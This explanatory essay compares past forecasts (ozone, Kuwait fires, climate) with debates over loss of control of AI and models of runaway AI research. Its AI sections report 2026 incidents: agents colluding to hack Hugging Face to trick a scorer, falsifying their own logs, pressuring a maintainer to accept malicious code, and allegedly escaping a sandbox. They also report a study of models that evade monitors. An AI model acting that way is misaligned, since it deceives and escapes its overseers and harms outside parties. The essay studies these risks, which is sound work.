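In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in October, during the southern spring. No standard model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but the software flagged them as probable errors because they were far outside the expected range.

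The models had mostly represented reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Reactions on the surfaces of the cloud particles turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks up in spring. The original two-step cycle also needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the heights where most of the Antarctic ozone disappeared. In 1987, Luisa and Mario Molina proposed another cycle, in which two ClO molecules combine and sunlight then releases their chlorine. Changing the rates of the reactions already in the models could not have made up for these missing processes.

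Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but later models badly underestimated how quickly and severely ozone would be lost over Antarctica. Estimates of ozone loss fell between 1979 and 1984 because measurements had improved. The 1984 range was narrower than the 1976 range only because chemists knew more about the reactions they had included.

Governments acted both before and after the discovery. In the late 1970s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans because of the theory. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but not to cut emissions. In September 1987, as Rowland recounts in This Week's Citation Classic (1987), they agreed on a protocol to control CFC emissions. The Montreal Protocol, as it is known, required industrialised countries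 to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The negotiators knew about the Antarctic hole, but scientists were still arguing about its cause. The strongest evidence came from aircraft that flew into the hole that same month and found that ozone was lowest where ClO was highest. Countries agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, once the role of CFCs was clear. It is hard to say how much the hole and the earlier forecasts each contributed to the 1987 agreement. The earlier work had at least given governments a theory, measurements and a treaty to build on when the hole was reported.

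### The Kuwait oil fires

Early in 1991, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Some scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, had warned that smoke from such fires could affect the climate far beyond the Gulf. Sagan had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. He thought the oil smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia, and he compared the possible effects to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" in parts of Europe and North America.

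The mechanism was plausible. Dark smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it can lift itself. Rain soon washes out smoke near the ground, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, where smoke can remain for months. How long it stays matters because, once the fires have burned steadily for a while, the total amount of smoke in the air is:

smoke in the air = amount emitted per day × average number of days it stays there

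If the fires emit 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, the air holds 17,000 tonnes when soot stays up for 5 days and 680,000 tonnes when it stays up for 200 days (both durations are invented). The effect on sunlight also depends on how dark each tonne is, so doubling each of the estimates of emissions, duration and darkness would make the forecast eight times as large.

Before the Kuwait oil fires, forecasters could study smoke from smaller oil fires and had a rough idea of how much oil might burn, but they had never observed hundreds of wells burning together for months. Not everyone expected widespread effects. Keith Browning and colleagues at the UK Meteorological Office published *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait* in May 1991, while the wells were still burning. They calculated that the fires would have severe effects in the region but would not seriously disrupt the Asian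 monsoon or the global climate.

Researchers flew through the smoke that spring, and Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke reported the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992). The wells were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day and emitting about 3,400 tonnes of soot. In parts of the Gulf region, the smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sun's radiation. But Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant, because the fires emitted fewer particles than expected and the smoke was less black than expected, stayed fairly low and did not last long in the air.

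Part of the difference came from brine, which rose with the oil in some wells and made their smoke pale. Salty particles also take up water easily, so clouds and rain could remove them sooner than pure soot. A forecast that assumed dry, black smoke would miss both effects, each of which made the real smoke less dangerous than forecast.

Sagan later included the forecast among his mistakes. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), he wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and that temperatures over the Gulf had dropped by 4 to 6°C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. He had correctly predicted the darkness under the smoke but overestimated how far the effects would spread.

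Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put a large amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, which cooled the Earth by about half a degree the following year. Someone who looked only at global temperatures might have thought the warning about Kuwait had come true. Hobbs and Radke could reject it because they had measured the smoke's height, darkness and lifetime, on which the fires' effect on the climate depended.

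### Past projections of global warming

Climate models offer a larger set of forecasts that anyone can now check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards.

When the first of these appeared, global temperatures had been flat or had fallen slightly since the 1940s, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming that followed. The models relied instead on physics that scientists could test separately, such as how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, which they had measured in laboratories.

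A temperature projection can be wrong because the model warms too much or too little in response to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these errors using radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

In a hypothetical example, a model projects 0.3°C of warming per decade because it assumes that forcing will rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.4 and temperatures by 0.2°C, so the projected warming is 50% too high. But the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both the model and the real world, so the model responds correctly and the modeller's assumption about emissions is wrong.

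This correction raised the number of projections consistent with observations from 10 of 17 to 14. The middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which had projected about 50% too much warming, was among those that improved most. Much of its error came from assuming that methane and CFCs would increase more than they did. CFC emissions fell partly because of the Montreal Protocol, so a policy based on other models made this projection look worse.

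Whether to use 10 or 14 depends on the purpose. The corrected figure, 14, is better for judging how well the models captured the physics, since no climate model could have predicted the outcome of a treaty negotiation. For a city planning its sea defences in 1988, 10 is the more relevant figure, because the city had to prepare for the actual warming and errors about future emissions mattered as much as any others.

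The result is good evidence that these models could predict average warming, though the 17 projections are not all independent. They come from 14 models, because Hansen's group contributed several scenarios. A projection counted as "consistent" if the difference between the projected and observed trends was within the range of uncertainty, which is wide for short periods. Some of the early models included only carbon dioxide. They left out both other greenhouse gases, which warm the Earth, and airborne particles such as sulphates, which on balance cool it, so the errors partly cancelled out.

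Average temperature is also relatively easy to forecast, because it responds fairly smoothly to the total forcing. Forecasting it well doesn't show that the same models can predict a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, which depends on how close the system is to a threshold.

### Why some forecasts did better

The ignition and global warming forecasts both relied mainly on an energy balance. Researchers knew the main ways each system gained and lost energy, and could estimate the amounts without observing the outcome. The ozone forecast was similarly based on laboratory chemistry, which is why its central claim survived even though estimates of ozone loss varied by a factor of four or more.

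Asking only for a bound also helped. Konopinski and his co-authors did not need the exact rate of nitrogen fusion, only a figure that the true rate would not exceed. The maximum yield for Castle Bravo served a similar purpose. But a bound protects people only from the errors it covers, and the islanders were exposed because the fallout model was wrong.

| Case | Main error | Effect on the forecast |
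|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Fusion rate set too high on purpose | Risk overstated, but the conclusion was correct |
| Castle Bravo, yield | Cause disputed | Most probable yield less than half the actual one |
| Castle Bravo, fallout | Too little allowance for the stratospheric cloud | Danger to inhabited islands missed |
| Ozone | Reactions on polar cloud particles left out | Antarctic loss missed |
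| Kuwait fires | Smoke assumed too plentiful, dark, high and long-lasting | Wide climatic effects wrongly predicted |
| Global warming | Wrong assumptions about emissions in several projections | Some projections too high or too low |

Missing or badly represented processes led to the largest errors. They made the ozone and fallout forecasts too reassuring and the Kuwait forecast too alarming, so forecasters cannot correct for structural error by routinely raising or lowering their estimates. It is more useful to look for signs that a model is being used outside the conditions in which anyone has checked it. The Bravo planners, for example, were extrapolating from a desert explosion thousands of times smaller. In the Kuwait case, competent modellers disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, which showed where a measurement would be most useful.

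The ozone case is less encouraging on this point. Chemists continually tested the model and revised their estimates for good reasons, but they learned what it was missing only from observations of the Antarctic. Fortunately, those observations came while governments could still respond.

We can't estimate how often untested models are right from these five cases. They are famous and well documented, and a forecast is more likely to become famous if it was dramatically wrong or concerned the end of the world. Many dull forecasts that turned out roughly right, or were forgotten, are missing. A list like this can also include false alarms about human extinction but no correct predictions of it, because nobody would be left to compile the list if the atmosphere had ignited. A fairer estimate would require a register that recorded forecasts before their outcomes were known.

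## Does AI give early evidence of a loss of human control?

AI has already given some early evidence of a loss of human control. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, went beyond the limits of their tests and acted against real people and organisations before their operators regained control. People still disagree about how much we can learn from these incidents about a full loss of control, in which nobody has a clear way to regain it.

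Some people use the term "loss of control" more broadly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. His main example was a July incident from which people recovered.

The case that decisive evidence will come too late has four premises, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

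- Signs of danger will stay ambiguous, and people will hesitate to act on them.
- Developers will correct the faults they can see, which may leave the dangerous ones in place.
- The behaviour of a weak AI system reveals little about what it would do if it could take control.
- Once a system can take control, people can no longer correct it.

### The missing fire alarm

In 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

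Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look frightened, and they take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But an alarm gets people out of the building, because everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

His essay is therefore partly about social permission to act, but it also claims that experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Other people had said much the same when flight was decades away. If experts are about equally likely to say "fifty years" whether a breakthrough is near or far off, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Progress in AI can be ambiguous too. When a computer beat the world chess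 champion in 1997, people learned partly that machines had improved and partly that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

However, a few famous misjudgements can't show how often experts are wrong. The essay is also mostly about when AGI will arrive, which is a different question from whether people will stay in control of it. An incident could be evidence about control without helping anyone predict when AGI will arrive.

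Grace (2021) replied that most dangers, including fires, lack a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm rang as well. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, ten people died in the restaurant, apparently after some diners were reluctant to leave before they finished their meals or paid. Grace suggested that alarms may help mainly by giving a cautious person something objective to point to.

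Grace thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, they discuss it, and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. This seems a better description of how most warnings work, and it weakens the claim that people will do nothing until the end. But Grace admits that the process "doesn’t look obviously up to the challenge".

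### When trial and correction fails

Engineers in most fields build something, see what goes wrong and correct it. In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that if this approach works for AI, people will probably survive anyway. He thought safety researchers should concentrate on scenarios where it fails, because the dangerous scenarios are mostly of that kind.

This argument is about where to direct effort and does not show that trial and correction will fail. Wentworth had separate reasons for expecting failure, one of which was that correction can hide faults. Suppose an executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can fix the errors or stop the software from reporting them, and the dashboard looks the same either way. Wentworth thought that training AI systems on human ratings has a similar effect, because it removes the faults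 that raters notice and favours the ones they miss.

Other faults take too long to appear, or nobody thinks to look for them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of use. In a hypothetical example from Wentworth, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could be used as a bomb.

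Critics objected that feedback can be partly effective. Training on human ratings corrects some faults and hides others, so the outcome depends on whether developers correct enough faults before the stakes become too high. Wentworth replied that companies already correct visible faults for commercial reasons, so more research of this kind would make a difference only in the narrow range of cases where ordinary correction falls just short. His critics thought the range could be wider, because finding failures earlier would give researchers time to develop better methods.

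The critics seem right that feedback is rarely either perfect or useless. In the dashboard example, customer complaints could reveal the hidden errors, since nobody is paying the programmers to reduce complaints. The number of rounds of correction also matters. If each round removes half the remaining serious faults (an invented rate), three rounds leave 1 in 8 of them and ten rounds leave about 1 in 1,000. Slower progress in AI allows more rounds, although each new generation of systems may bring new faults.

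### Before and after

The claim that AI systems may change once they can take control is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the main passage to dispute it. According to the passage, an AI system is at first too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, but after a certain point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before this point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

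A system's behaviour could change as it becomes more capable for at least two reasons. If its goals conflict with its developers' goals, it might behave well while it is weak to avoid being retrained. Or it might have no such plan but gain options it never had before. In both cases, early good behaviour is poor evidence of what the system will do later. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when this happens.

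People may still be able to learn something before the first critical attempt, even if that attempt must succeed. Physicists had to be right the first time about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but researchers could safely measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that engineers can test ideas and theories beforehand. The main question is how likely a method that works on weak AI systems is to work on strong ones.

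Let p be the probability that a safety method works on weak systems, and let t be the probability that it also works on strong systems if it works on weak ones. If a method that fails on weak systems would fail on strong ones as well, then:

chance of success at the first critical attempt = p × t

Suppose testing and correction raise p from 50% to 95%. If t is 90%, the chance of success rises from 45% to about 86%. If t is 20%, it rises from 10% to 19%. Early testing nearly doubles the chance of success in both cases, but in the second, failure is still much more likely.

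Barnett and colleagues expect early lessons to carry over because they see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not take over the world. AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. They add that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them.

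Yudkowsky and Soares reply by analogy that if people tried to enslave young dragons, how quickly the dragons grew up would not matter much, because they would turn on their captors once grown. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

As the analogy suggests, capability can rise smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. A system that waits to act until it is likely to win would look safe before that. But to wait successfully, it must judge its own chances well. Suppose 1,000 AI systems have hidden hostile goals, and each has a 0.5% chance of acting too early. If they decide independently, the chance that none exposes the others by doing so is only about 0.7%. If they are copies that all make the same judgement, that chance is 99.5%. The theory of patient AI systems can therefore make predictions, but they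 depend heavily on how alike the systems are.

### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues, of the AI company Mechanize, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should predict something about today's AI systems, because it describes how today's training methods shape a system's motives. If the theory makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for evidence that a hostile superintelligence already exists, which they say would be unreasonable.

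Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour in chatbots is weak evidence about their motives, because developers trained them until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could cast suspicion on anyone. They give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, who might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. They say the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

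The cookies are almost no help in telling the two explanations apart. We trust the colleague because, after long experience with people, we start with a very low probability of poisoning. We have no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people, so the example mostly shows that the disagreement is about the starting probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list bad behaviour that they think supports their theory, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Counting these cases while discounting all the friendly conversations can be consistent, because bad behaviour may be much stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a given test with a probability of 2% if the theory is true and 0.1% if it is false (again, invented numbers). Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, while bad behaviour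 has a ratio of 20.

The ratio of 20 depends on bad behaviour being much more probable under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, and Barnett and colleagues have a good objection to that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems will have alien drives, but blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. A model that had learned human habits from our writing would produce them too. These cases may therefore be strong evidence that training does not fully control a model, but only weak evidence that its motives are alien.

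The theoretical part of the dispute is about whether evolution is a good analogy for AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI system will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection changes only genes, which hold little of what a brain contains, whereas training directly adjusts all the connections in an artificial network. They consider training closer to a child learning from its culture, since a child's upbringing predicts its values fairly well.

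Even if the unfalsifiability charge is correct, it shows only that the case for danger rests on theory, not that AI is safe. Barnett and colleagues also extrapolate when they expect trial and correction to keep working on systems far more capable than GPT-5. But they did make a claim that later events could test. In November 2025, they wrote that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by a route its developers did not intend.

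### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and broke into its systems.

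What the attack is evidence of depends partly on the agents' motive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believed the attackers were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, read the agents' records and found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

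Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most of those active at the time quickly joined it. The report also describes one agent that refused to join.

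Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the falsification was aimed at deceiving the scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records, so this fairly directly supports Wentworth's worry that pressure for good scores can make faults harder to see.

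The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that she had not expected the scale of the cooperation or the attempts to alter records. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She was not sure that people would get another warning this clear before it was too late, because later agents might conceal their actions better and companies might play down what they find.

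The evidence came too late to warn of the attack itself. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. The evidence did leave time to prepare for later incidents, and OpenAI said it was improving its isolation and monitoring of agents.

### Other incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

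| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

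The counts don't reliably show how agents behave in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without breaking its limits, although others broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent observations.

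AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. If an agent believed everything was a fictional exercise, its behavior would be weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real. But the agent would still be dangerous if it could not tell fiction from reality.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, an agent left its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents when it had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures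 are right, anyone who counted public reports would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

### What each side should have expected

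The following table compares three possibilities for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, with invented probabilities and equal starting beliefs.

| Possibility | Probability of such an attack by mid-2026 | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults appear early, and developers correct them in time | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Faults appear early, but grow faster than developers correct them | 60% | 33% | 60% |
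| AI systems hide hostile goals until they can win | 10% | 33% | 10% |

The third possibility is unlikely because the attack was conspicuous and likely to lead to stricter controls, which a patient system would try to avoid. It remains possible because a model could cheat on a test today and still behave differently once it had more power.

With these numbers, the combined probability of the two dangerous possibilities rises only from 67% to 70%, but the attack changes which one looks more likely. It is evidence against the idea that AI systems will give no sign before they can take control, and for the idea that they will give signs but people will respond too slowly.

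The overall result depends mostly on how surprising the attack would be if developers could correct faults in time. If the probability in the first row were 10% instead of 30%, the combined probability of danger would rise to about 88%. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as a plausible risk, so this kind of behaviour fits their view well, though its scale fits less well because they had emphasised how much more controllable models had become. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that training did not produce the behaviour its developers wanted. But they had said that the preferences of a mature AI system would be "practically impossible to predict", so they can hardly claim to have predicted this behaviour.

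Probabilities that both sides had written down before July would be better. People who choose them after learning what happened can easily make their own view look successful.

Later incidents can help distinguish the first two possibilities. If corrections are working, serious incidents should become rarer relative to the number and capability of agents in use. A raw count of incidents would not show whether they are working, because it also rises when companies run more agents or look harder for problems. The alleged escape in September is some evidence that OpenAI's first round of corrections was not enough, but its quick detection suggests that the company's monitoring had improved.

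### Predicting loss of control from behaviour

A study from November 2026 tried to produce the kind of testable prediction that Barnett and colleagues had asked for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, started from theories of human crime, which explain harmful acts by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. They scored AI models on three similar factors: misaligned motive (M), harmful capability (C) and the ability to evade monitoring (E). The overall score is:

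loss-of-control score = M × C × E

Because the factors multiply, a model that scores near zero on any of them gets a low overall score, however high the other two are. For example, values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 give an overall score of 0.096. If monitoring evasion fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the overall score would be 0.024.

Huang and colleagues divided the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking ability and deception, and measured them with 29 sets of tests. They then placed 13 models in longer simulations in a contained environment, using 20 scenarios with 20 cases each (400 in total). A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a second AI model monitoring it did not notice.

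Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual combinations of model and scenario, it was 0.57. A straight line therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in the first case and 32% in the second (the squares of the correlations). The score was better at ranking models than at predicting how a model would behave in a particular scenario.

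Thirteen models is also a small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.84. Even this wide interval assumes that the models are independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities, so capability alone did not explain the differences between models. Huang and colleagues link Gemini 3 Pro's higher failure rate to its stronger tendency to evade monitoring. When they retrained one Qwen model on its weaknesses and told the monitor what to look for, the model's failure rate fell from 32% to 22%. This supports the case for trial and correction, but a model that fails that often in such cases is still far from safe.

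The simulations were separate from the shorter tests but not a fully independent check on them. Huang and colleagues built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, so some correlation between the two sets of results was to be expected. In several of the published examples, the instructions also push the model towards the harmful objective. A model that fails such a case may be following bad instructions rather than developing a harmful goal by itself.

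These results do not show that the score works beyond the tested systems. The 13 models do not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5, and nobody has observed a real loss of control to compare with the simulated ones. The scores, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, are not probabilities of losing control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations are needed. A stronger test would be to publish a new model's score before measuring how often the model fails in scenarios designed by other researchers.

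The score would be least reliable for the patient systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. If a model showed no sign of a harmful motive during the tests, its value for M would be close to zero, and so would its overall score.

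## What do dynamical models of AI development predict, and how firmly?

Dynamical models of AI development predict that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research. One model also predicts that a growing share of those systems' work could undermine human oversight. Neither prediction is firm, because the outcomes depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

### A feedback loop in AI research

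AI companies use AI systems to improve AI software, and better software makes the systems more useful for research. Whether this loop makes progress faster and faster depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) studies the loop in a future where AI systems do all the research and the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. In its simplest example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

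If the doublings need only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the doubling times would add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the example would become infinite. Real software would reach physical limits first, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research.

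The general version of the model uses a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If research speed is proportional to the software level, the research also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

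2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. In the following table, the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the third doubling, compared with the first | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 53 months |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 12 months |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 9 months |
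| 3 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 3 months |

The rows for r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 would be very hard to tell apart in practice, because their third doublings differ in length by only about 15%. Real estimates of doubling times can be much less precise than that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Yet with an r of 1.05, software in the model becomes infinitely good after about 31 months, while with an r of 0.95 each doubling takes longer than the last. This is another identifiability problem, like the epidemics with different ceilings.

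For people who have to respond, though, the two paths are fairly similar. Software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient after ten doublings, which take 9 months on one path and 12 on the other. Showing that r was slightly below 1 would therefore rule out infinite acceleration but not very fast acceleration. Eth and Davidson similarly point out that an r of 0.7 still gives about a 30-fold improvement in the first year.

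### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 because efficiency leaves out some improvements, such as entirely new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period the estimates cover but would be fixed in their scenario. The final range is consistent with either a slowdown or a rapid acceleration, and both adjustments are largely matters of judgment.

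The second adjustment matters a good deal because AI researchers need computers to run experiments, so some past progress may have come from having more of them. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available, which would not happen with fixed hardware. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

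Training a new system can also take months, much longer than a doubling time of a few days, but Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an acceleration without stopping it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could train a system in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. They admit that this might not work if progress kept depending on long training runs.

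Davidson and Thomas Houlden later built a more detailed version of the model. They expected a significant extra acceleration around the time AI systems overtake the best human scientists, but said in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that guesswork and subjective judgment had significantly influenced their results.

Hardware will probably not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In one simulation, where AI systems did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. As in the simpler model, the result depends on the loops being stronger than diminishing returns.

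### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so a forecaster also needs to know how much each improvement in AI adds to research today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that progress probably would not accelerate now if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

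Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on research had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.

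With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. The extra 4.5 points therefore have to double the effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

Nobody has measured the gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that the company's AI model, Claude, made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was uncertain and possibly zero. If it was zero, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below 15%.

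Their conclusion depends on the return to research, however. They took the threefold annual improvement in algorithms from a 2024 study, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point:

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Gain per point needed | If AI has made researchers 4 times as productive (9% per point) | If AI has made them twice as productive (4% per point) |
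|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | Not self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |
| 10-fold | 7% | Self-sustaining | Not self-sustaining |

The top right corner of the table is probably closer to the truth than the bottom left. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and research effort is probably growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, two published estimates of the same quantity lead to opposite conclusions when each is combined with Anthropic's figure.

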